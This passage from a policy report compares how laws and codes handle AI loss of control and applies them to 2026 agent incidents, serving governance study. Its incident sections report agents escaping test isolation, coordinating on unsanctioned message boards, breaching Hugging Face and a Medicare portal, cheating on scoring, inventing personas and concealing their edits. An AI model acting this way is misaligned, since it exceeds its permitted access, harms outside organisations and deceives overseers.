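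The researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills that were public by July 30, 2026. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, ways of evaluating models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and duties to report serious incidents. They usually counted each relevant section as one "provision", which gave 382 provisions from 101 texts. They also recorded where a full search had found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each place. They found nothing for South Africa because its government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

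Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision on general-purpose AI. But non-binding guidance can still influence what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the UAE that ignored its central bank's guidance would risk its licence.

The paper is a working draft, and its numbers depend partly on judgement, such as whether a passage about human oversight was about loss of control. The researchers used an AI model to find and classify most of the provisions, then checked each one against the original text, but they relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and German. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results do not represent the rest of the world. Their categories come partly from EU law, which makes the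 EU look more complete than it might under another scheme. They excluded defence and national security, where some governments may keep their rules on weapons.

Two other choices make it easier to find loss of control. The study defines it broadly, including systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, even if regaining control would take little effort. The study also included texts about AI in general if they had a provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift, while for most other dangers the criteria were stricter. If the counts for these two dangers are still low, the method is probably not the reason.

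### Which risks the provisions name

Among the provisions on risk assessment, 29 concern risks that cut across several areas, 21 name fundamental rights and 21 name cyber risks. Fifteen name threats to democracy or the manipulation of society. Loss of control and CBRN uplift appear in 11 each, and the concentration of power appears in five. The figures overlap because one provision can name several risks.

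Loss of control appears as often as CBRN weapons, which is perhaps surprising because official statements regularly put weapons first. Only five of the 11 provisions on loss of control require an assessment before release, and all five are in EU texts. Another four assign the task to public authorities, which monitor from outside after release. The United Kingdom names more kinds of risk than any other government outside the EU, but only in recommendations that leave the monitoring to the state.

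The five EU provisions may come from fewer than five documents, because the researchers counted sections and one long document could contain several. At most one of the five is binding, since the researchers found only one binding EU provision on risk assessment. South Korea has five binding provisions on risk assessment, but none names loss of control. The dataset therefore contains very little binding law that requires developers to assess this danger before release.

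Several governments have drafted stricter laws. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require developers to assess risks and evaluate their models, but none had passed by the end of July. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its current form.

### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

Schwab and colleagues also counted 127 prohibitions. Ninety ban a use of AI regardless of the system's capabilities, 24 target a capability regardless of how it is used, and 13 target a harmful outcome. The UAE has ten of the 24 capability bans, Australia six and India three.

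Bans on uses are common because governments can often model them on older laws. A country that already punishes people for making sexual images of children can extend that offence, which its police already know how to investigate, to computer-generated images. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

This approach suits misuse, where there is a person to prosecute. It is harder to apply to an agent that acts against its operator's wishes, because the operator may have used it lawfully. A ban on certain uses could still limit an agent's opportunities to do harm. For example, a government could forbid companies to let an agent run a power grid unsupervised, which would follow Stix and colleagues' advice to start with access and permissions. But Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition on autonomous control of critical infrastructure.

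Bans on capabilities can in principle apply before release, since testers can check what a model is able to do, but none of the prohibitions sets a capability threshold. A rule against self-replication, for instance, could apply to a model that copied a file after detailed instructions, or only to one that rented a server and installed itself there unaided. Developers, testers and courts would have to decide which models the rule covers.

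In the domains with the highest potential severity, the researchers found one prohibition on CBRN uplift and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Loss of control accounts for more than half of the prohibitions in these domains, but nearly three-quarters of those are in texts from the UAE. Existing criminal law may partly explain this difference. Governments already forbid people to make nerve agents or break into computers, so they may see no need for a separate AI rule, but no comparable body of older law covers machines that escape control.

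Provisions for enforcement are also weak. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. The rest usually rely on the company to monitor itself. This is a particular weakness for loss of control, because a company might not know that its agent had evaded the monitoring.

### One risk in four wordings

Four of the texts in the mapping all address loss of control, but Schwab and colleagues found that no two of them shared a threshold or a trigger.

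| Text | How it addresses loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UAE ethics texts | AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people | Guidance |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework (2026) | Limits on self-replication; kill switches that work in real time | Mandatory for state government agencies |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | A person must approve critical actions that an AI system would otherwise take autonomously | Guidance |
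| EU Code of Practice | The developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary, for companies that sign |

Suppose a public hospital leaves an agent to upgrade its computers overnight. The agent copies itself to a second server so it can continue if the first restarts. It then deletes the hospital's backups to free space. It records both steps openly in its log, and no patient is harmed.

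The UAE's wording would not clearly cover the episode, because the agent has not hurt or deceived anyone. It might apply if a doctor needed a deleted record the next day and a patient suffered as a result, but by then the agent would have finished. The wording would cover an agent that told a harmless lie about its progress, which most people would find less alarming than the deletion.

In New South Wales, the copy on the second server could breach the limit on self-replication. Staff could use the kill switch to stop the agent, but only if somebody was watching and the switch also stopped the copy. Neither measure specifically covers deleting backups. The state's framework also includes questions for agencies about whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation.

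India's guidelines would probably have required a person to approve the deletion, since backups are critical to a hospital. It is less clear whether they would have required approval for the copying, because moving a program to another server can be routine. Such a rule could prevent the damage, not just respond to it. But it needs someone to be available at two in the morning, and it brings back the step-by-step approval that long-horizon agents are designed to avoid. If the hospital defined "critical" broadly, staff would have to approve many requests overnight, but a narrow definition could let the agent do a lot of harm through actions that each seemed minor.

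The EU's wording applies much earlier, and to the developer instead of the hospital. Before release, the developer would have had to consider whether the model might behave like this, and hold it back if the risk was unacceptable by the developer's own criteria. The hospital has no duty under the Code. If the developer had judged the risk acceptable, it would not have had to hold the model back, and the hospital would depend on whatever controls it had set up.

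## Who drafts these lists, and how do they decide what goes in?

The lists differ in wording partly because different kinds of people write them. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU Code. A state senator wrote California's law after a veto and an expert report had changed what was possible. White House officials, company executives and a former presidential adviser argued over Executive Order 14409 until shortly before Trump signed it.

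### How wording travels between texts

Drafters borrow a lot from earlier documents. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. The declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later, and the Act's preamble contains the same phrase.

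In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, issued a more specific statement in Seoul. They recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" through getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. A model can fit this description before it has hurt anyone. The word "propensity" also covers what a model tends to do, which the American lists of the time mostly left out.

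The Seoul statement came too late for the AI Act, which EU governments had approved the day before, but in time for the Code. The Act requires the drafters of any code to take account of international approaches, so some borrowing was a legal duty. Having the same people work on several texts also helped. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the Code's four working groups, and the report and the Code both define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of another group, was a lead writer of the expert report behind SB 53.

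| Idea | Early appearance | Later appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration | AI Act preamble |
| Capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models | Bletchley Declaration | AI Act definition of high-impact capabilities |
| Models that copy themselves | Executive Order 14110, in its reporting rules | AI Act preamble, Seoul statement, EU Code |
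| Evading human control or oversight | Executive Order 14110 | Seoul statement, EU Code, SB 53 |
| Unsupervised conduct that would be a crime if a human did it | California's SB 1047 | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, House bills |

Some of these matches could be coincidence, since "evading control" is a natural phrase, but the Bletchley sentence is too distinctive for that. Lawmakers also add conditions when they put these ideas into binding law. In Seoul, ministers could describe evasion of oversight as a severe risk in itself because their statement imposed no obligations. California's legislators, who were creating duties and fines, tied it to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

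### Four versions of the EU Code

The EU's AI Office chose the Code's chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake. They wrote the text, and anyone following the process could read each version and object to it. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

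The first draft, from November 14, 2024, had six types of systemic risk. Law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, lists them as cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, from December 19, changed "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight".

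The chairs made the largest change in the third draft, on March 11, 2025, when they cut the required list to the four dangers it still contains. They made automated AI research part of loss of control, and restored that category's old name because respondents had found it clearer. They put discrimination on an optional list, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material, democratic processes and the environment. Developers had to consider these risks only when deciding whether to select additional risks for full assessment.

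The chairs gave two reasons for moving these risks. They wanted the list to keep to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. They also thought that other parts of the Act, or other laws such as the EU's data-protection and platform rules, dealt better with the risks they moved.

Digital-rights groups objected within a week. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights. It also disputes the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The other laws leave gaps, too. The platform rules, for example, require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million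 monthly users in the EU, and a model developer might not run such a service.

In a joint letter the following month, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". The chairs had defended their approach partly by saying that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories replied that nearly all of those frameworks ignored human rights.

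The critics were right that the required list favours the concerns of AI-safety researchers and security officials. It is harder to say whether the chairs misread the Act, because its phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" gave them a reasonable basis for a short list. Their argument that other laws already cover risks to rights is weaker, because criminal law also covers hacking and chemical weapons, and nobody proposed moving those to the optional list. The critics wanted risks to rights added to the required list and did not ask for loss of control to be removed.

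*EU AI Act*, a response from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the whole required list as a burden on smaller developers and researchers. It called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four dangers and said companies should concentrate on immediate concerns.

The final text of July 10, 2025 kept the four required risks and called for developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. It also rewrote the entry on loss of control. The March entry covered an inability to oversee and control "autonomous" models that might lead to large-scale threats or other systemic risks, and it mentioned people deliberately modifying a model as a possible cause. The July entry covers losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It no longer specifies that the model be autonomous or that large-scale threats or other systemic risks might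 follow, and it omits deliberate modification as a possible cause.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It addressed loss of control in several ways, most directly by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, though its definitions did not use the phrase "loss of control".

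Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and asked a group of academics for advice.

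The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June. The report took no position on any particular bill. Following the *International AI Safety Report*, it separated malicious uses of AI from malfunctions and classed loss of control as a malfunction. The final version added that evidence of both CBRN uplift and loss of control had grown since the March draft. The report recommended transparency, outside assessment and a system for reporting adverse events, a much lighter approach than SB 1047's.

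Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing. After the report, he added requirements for transparency and incident reporting. The legislature's finding about "malicious uses and malfunctions" uses the report's categories. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, enacted 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes by a model | With "limited" human oversight | With "no meaningful" human oversight |
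| Evading the control of the developer or user | No separate entry | A form of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control, by name | Absent from the definitions | A reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model acting unasked | Reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | No separate entry |
| Full shutdown | Developers had to be able to do it | No such duty |

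SB 53 is more explicit about loss of control than SB 1047 but requires less of developers. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the episode made a critical harm more likely. New York later dropped a similar reporting requirement when it adopted California's wording. Neither state's law now has one, although Newsom's veto message did not single out the provision.

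### The order that Trump almost did not sign

Executive Order 14409 was a reaction to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. It could find and exploit software vulnerabilities far faster than earlier models. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to a controlled group of organisations.

Officials first discussed a much stronger order than the one that resulted. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted companies to show that new models were safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". (The Food and Drug Administration must approve medicines before anyone can sell them.) *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on May 7 that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. A day later, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security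 Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that required no approval.

By the third week of May the White House had drafted an executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft in full. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft also could not be read as authorising compulsory licences.

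Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. One source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

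Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only two notable differences: the 90-day period became 30 days, and the order added consultation with NIST through the Secretary of Commerce. Some companies had wanted 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and says he and an ally also pushed for the clause against compulsory licences. But that clause was already in the May draft, so it did not come from the final round of bargaining.

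The leaked draft and the signed order name only one dangerous capability, hacking, and both use the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities." Earlier drafts are known only through press reports, and those available don't mention biological weapons, deception or autonomy. A broader draft may have existed, but the public record shows officials negotiating how long the government could examine a model and whether companies had to cooperate. It shows no dispute over which other capabilities to look for.

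Control did come up in a related document, the national security memorandum that Trump issued on June 5 and that the White House fact sheet had praised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement covers the government's own tools and does not make uncontrollability a reason to review a company's model.

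### What gets a danger onto a list

Of these drafters, the EU's chairs came closest to publishing their criteria. Their third draft described systemic risks as specific to advanced capabilities, large in effect, fast, liable to cascade, hard to reverse, and able to be caused by a small group or a few events. Loss of control has nearly all of these features, since an agent can act faster than its overseers and might be impossible to recall. But the features mostly describe how bad a harm would be, and don't cover how likely it is or whether anyone can measure it.

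American statutes measure severity by the deaths or dollar losses from a single incident. A legislator can estimate the casualties from a nerve agent or the cost of a failed power grid from past attacks and blackouts. Loss of control might be worse than either, but Stix and colleagues looked in 2025 for a real case above their damage threshold and found none.

Drafters also want a threat model, a step-by-step account of who would cause the harm and how. For hacking, they have plenty of real attackers to study. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren notes that Google has documented state-aligned groups using frontier models to automate attacks. For biological weapons, the usual account involves a novice who gets expert help. An account of loss of control needs more assumptions, including why the model would resist its operators and how it would keep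 going after they noticed. Specialists disagree about each of these assumptions.

A capability is much more likely to be listed if an agency already works on it. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury all had cyber work under way, and the Energy Department has handled nuclear secrets for decades. Agencies even compete for the work, and *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department over who should evaluate models. No American agency has loss of control as an established mission, and CAISI, the nearest candidate, was losing influence at the time. The EU's AI Office was new and had no older agencies competing for parts of its list, which may be one reason loss of control was easier to include there.

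The available tests have the same effect. Testers can count the vulnerabilities a model finds, or run an uplift study for biological weapons. Hugging Face complained, in essence, that cyber offence was the only item on the EU list that could readily be measured this way. A drafter who needs a threshold within 60 days, as Trump's officials did, will naturally choose something agencies can already test.

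The last consideration is what companies and politicians will accept. A former official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that the administration did not see its job as telling companies not to develop AI "that can do X". Its early hostility to "guardrails" had also left it without a good word for its new policy. Focusing on cybersecurity avoided much of this problem, because officials could present testing as help for hospitals and banks. Loss of control sounded like the "doomer" cause that Trump's advisers had spent a year mocking. In Brussels, discrimination seems to have been the politically harder risk to include. Weapons and hacking were acceptable in both Washington and Brussels.

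### Why drafters add a compute threshold

Developers need to know in advance whether the rules will apply to them, but a list of dangerous capabilities isn't enough to work this out, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. Thresholds based on training computation address this problem because a company can estimate the computation beforehand. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

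Smaller companies also find the number reassuring because they can see at once that a rule will not apply to them. The 10^26 figure began as a provisional threshold in Executive Order 14110. It then appeared in SB 1047 and later in SB 53, the RAISE Act and South Korea's decree, outlasting the order even though research on models changed a good deal in the meantime. Each time legislators wanted to cover a narrower group, they added a financial test, first based on training cost and then on company revenue.

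Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to all of these thresholds. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) develop it further in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, arguing that a compute threshold may miss a small system deep inside critical infrastructure while catching a large one that few people depend on. Measuring a single model's training also wouldn't reveal failures that spread among many interacting agents, which they would examine the way financial regulators examine how one bank's collapse spreads to others.

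The problem is worse for long-running agents. Nguyen, in the joint commentary with Ferren, points out that a model that seems unremarkable alone may become a potent cyber tool in an automated pipeline with access to real systems. If a company gives last year's model a command line, a budget and a week to work, the model's training compute stays the same. The EU Code partly corrects for this by asking developers to consider tools and autonomy once a model is in scope. A compute threshold can therefore work as a first filter for a list of dangerous capabilities, but it would be a poor substitute for the list.

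### Leaving the list to a classified process

Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark instead of a compute threshold. The voluntary framework around it is unclassified, but officials chose not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) partly describes it, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. They said it defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", but did not clearly define either term. It excluded open models, which anyone can download. "National security risks" could include biological weapons or even an agent that escapes its operators, but the phrase may equally be a loose summary of the cyber test.

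There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published hacking test could teach attackers new methods, and developers could train their models to pass it. But publishing the names of the dangers would reveal little, as the EU's list and the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum both showed.

Secrecy also prevents public criticism, the main way people correct these lists. CDT was able to respond to the EU's third draft seven days after it appeared only because the chairs had publicly explained which risks they were moving and why. If the NSA began testing models for resistance to shutdown, or decided against it, civil-society groups would have nothing to respond to. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the order could leave gaps if officials drew the criteria for covered models too narrowly. Members of Congress without access to the classified material cannot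 tell whether that has happened.

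## Would the existing lists have covered the agent incidents of 2026?

Between April and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute got into other organisations' computer systems, or tried to, without anyone intending it. All three have published accounts, so the lists of dangers can be checked against real events. The most serious incident was the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Of the four texts this section applies to that breach, only the EU Code names this kind of event as a risk without tying it to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and lawyers dispute whether EU law covered the model responsible. None of the four clearly required OpenAI to report the breach.

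### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach back to May, two months before it happened. The company was training new research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It gave many of the agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. On May 12 one of them left a note in an internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month agents were using the service as a message board and had found a way onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not realise what the messages meant. Their repair happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

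One of the tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from a model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and never intended to release. By July 8 its agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. They divided the work, and some began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. On July 9 an agent took control of part of an application on Modal, a cloud platform. Over the following weekend agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

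Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), which reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on July 19. Staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing, and that a future breach of this kind could hit a bank or a hospital.

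The agents' instructions were to exploit the software in each task, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. At least one agent recognised the difference, reasoning that the task "asks exploit target, not external HF", and stopped. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part. The attack didn't help those that did. Many had found the right answer days earlier by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check their method.

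Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' reasoning and cooperation. Like OpenAI's account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate test, a second internal model picked up access that earlier agents had left behind.

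### The Australian health portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system three weeks before the Hugging Face breach. It was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on the morning of June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament).

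The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of some program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information. He still called the incident "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review, which was to consider new legislation.

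This case is in one way more worrying than the Hugging Face incident, because the Medicare agent had an ordinary research task that any policy analyst might set, while the ExploitGym agents had been told to hack something.

### Nineteen actions in Britain and three incidents at Anthropic

The UK incident happened between July 25 and July 28, days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, staff had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, asking agents to find their way through a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

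In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

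AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within its rules, which probably pushed the agents towards stranger methods. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

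After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for cases of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents involving six runs, the earliest in April. In each of the three, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described everything as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor, Claude did have internet access, and it attacked real companies. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by the time it signed the White House Accord in September.

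The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and kept going. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, decided that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
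- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the research model, which acted on false information and stopped when it found out. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which also found out but did not stop.

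### Late discoveries

A swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. OpenAI then published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four involving financial, medical and government data. It had flagged two of these as "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

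These numbers don't measure how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed and AISI's ten are one in twelve, but the two organisations ran different tasks with different instructions. The number of known incidents also depends on who has reviewed old records. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach in a review of what it called billions of runs.

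Reporting deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident, and discovery was sometimes slow. AISI noticed its agents' activity within about three days, but Anthropic took roughly three months to find its earliest case, and the affected companies it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. On September 10 it emailed the Australian agency at an address for tip-offs from the public. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the last part of that delay but not the first eight weeks.

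### Hugging Face under four sets of rules

The table applies four texts to Internal Model 1 and to what its agents did in July. The answers are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Text | Was the model covered? | Was the event a named risk? | Did OpenAI have to report it? | Did the rule apply during internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No; the government had not yet set a threshold | Only the hacking skill | No | Only if OpenAI chose to ask for an assessment |
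| California's SB 53 | Very probably | Yes, but only as a route to catastrophe | Arguable, under the entry on deception | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027; after that, very probably | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice | Disputed, because OpenAI never meant to release the model | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, if the model was covered | Yes under the Code; disputed under the AI Act |

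President Trump signed **Executive Order 14409** on June 2, but agencies had until August 1 to create the process for designating covered frontier models, so no model could have been designated in July. If the same thing happened today, Internal Model 1 would be a strong candidate, since its agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in the systems of two companies. But OpenAI would have to volunteer the model for assessment. Even then, the order ties the government's early access to a planned release to other trusted partners, and OpenAI had no such plan.

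The order's section on crime doesn't cover the breach either, because nobody at OpenAI had deployed the agents in order to access data unlawfully. The order also contains no duty to report an incident. The White House Accord fits the breach much better, because the companies that signed it promised to prevent unintended hacking, but they signed it only in September and it is voluntary.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for Internal Model 1, but it describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable models at the time, so it probably exceeds the threshold. OpenAI's revenue is also well above the level at which the law imposes its heaviest duties on large developers. Those duties cover internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, as Internal Model 1 later did.

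The agents' actions match two of the law's three kinds of dangerous conduct, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The breach caused far fewer deaths and injuries than that, and nobody has published a damage figure close to $1 billion. The law required OpenAI to consider beforehand whether conduct like this could lead to a catastrophe, but it does not prohibit the conduct itself.

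Whether OpenAI would have had to report the episode is less clear. The entry on loss of control does not apply because nobody was hurt. That leaves the entry on models that use deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents used administrator credentials that OpenAI had never issued to them, which a lawyer could call deceiving the company's security systems. But OpenAI attributes the behaviour to cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals, not to deceiving the company. The law's exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its description of the breach as a "warning shot" about possible loss of control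 suggests that the episode did.

If the entry applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery, until about August 4, to report the incident, and it made its public announcement two weeks before that deadline. But in late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. If that counted as discovering an incident, the report would have been due around the second week of June, a month before any agents reached Hugging Face. A report then might have prompted someone senior to ask what the agents were doing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one.

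From January 1, 2027, the results under New York's RAISE Act would be the same as under California's law, because the amended act uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and of deception by a model. The result would have been clearer under the earlier version, which had a broader reporting trigger, because OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the breach was no evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

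**The EU Code.** OpenAI has signed the Code, and the breach fits the Code's definition of loss of control quite well. For more than a week OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, although it could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. Several of the Code's sources of risk also describe the incident closely, including collusion between AI systems, lawlessness and access to tools. The stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would exclude it, since regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly. (OpenAI did pause some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost.)

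The Code's safety chapter also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on July 20, so its report would have been due on July 25. Under the chapter, neither a breach nor a loss of control has to involve an injury.

Whether any of this applied to Internal Model 1 depends on the AI Act's exemption for research, which is still disputed. The Commission also had no enforcement powers until August 2. The AI Office could more easily apply the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was not confined to OpenAI. Its agents had a smaller part in the breach, copying some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, but they were also in a test at the time.

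The House's FRONTIER Act would have made reporting much simpler had it been law, because its entry on loss of control doesn't include SB 53's wording about death and injury. In this case, whether SB 53's main entry applies depends on that wording.

### The case that a cyber list is enough

Officials who name only hacking might reply that they have covered runaway agents by implication. They could argue that an out-of-control agent has to keep working while its operators try to stop it, so it needs access to computers they don't want it to use. To get that access, it has to find and exploit weaknesses in software, which is exactly the skill a good cyber benchmark measures. On this view, any model capable of getting out of control should cross the cyber threshold, and the government doesn't need a second list.

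The Hugging Face breach supports much of this. Internal Model 1's agents got as far as they did because they were good at hacking, and a weaker model with the same tendencies would not have got out of the test environment.

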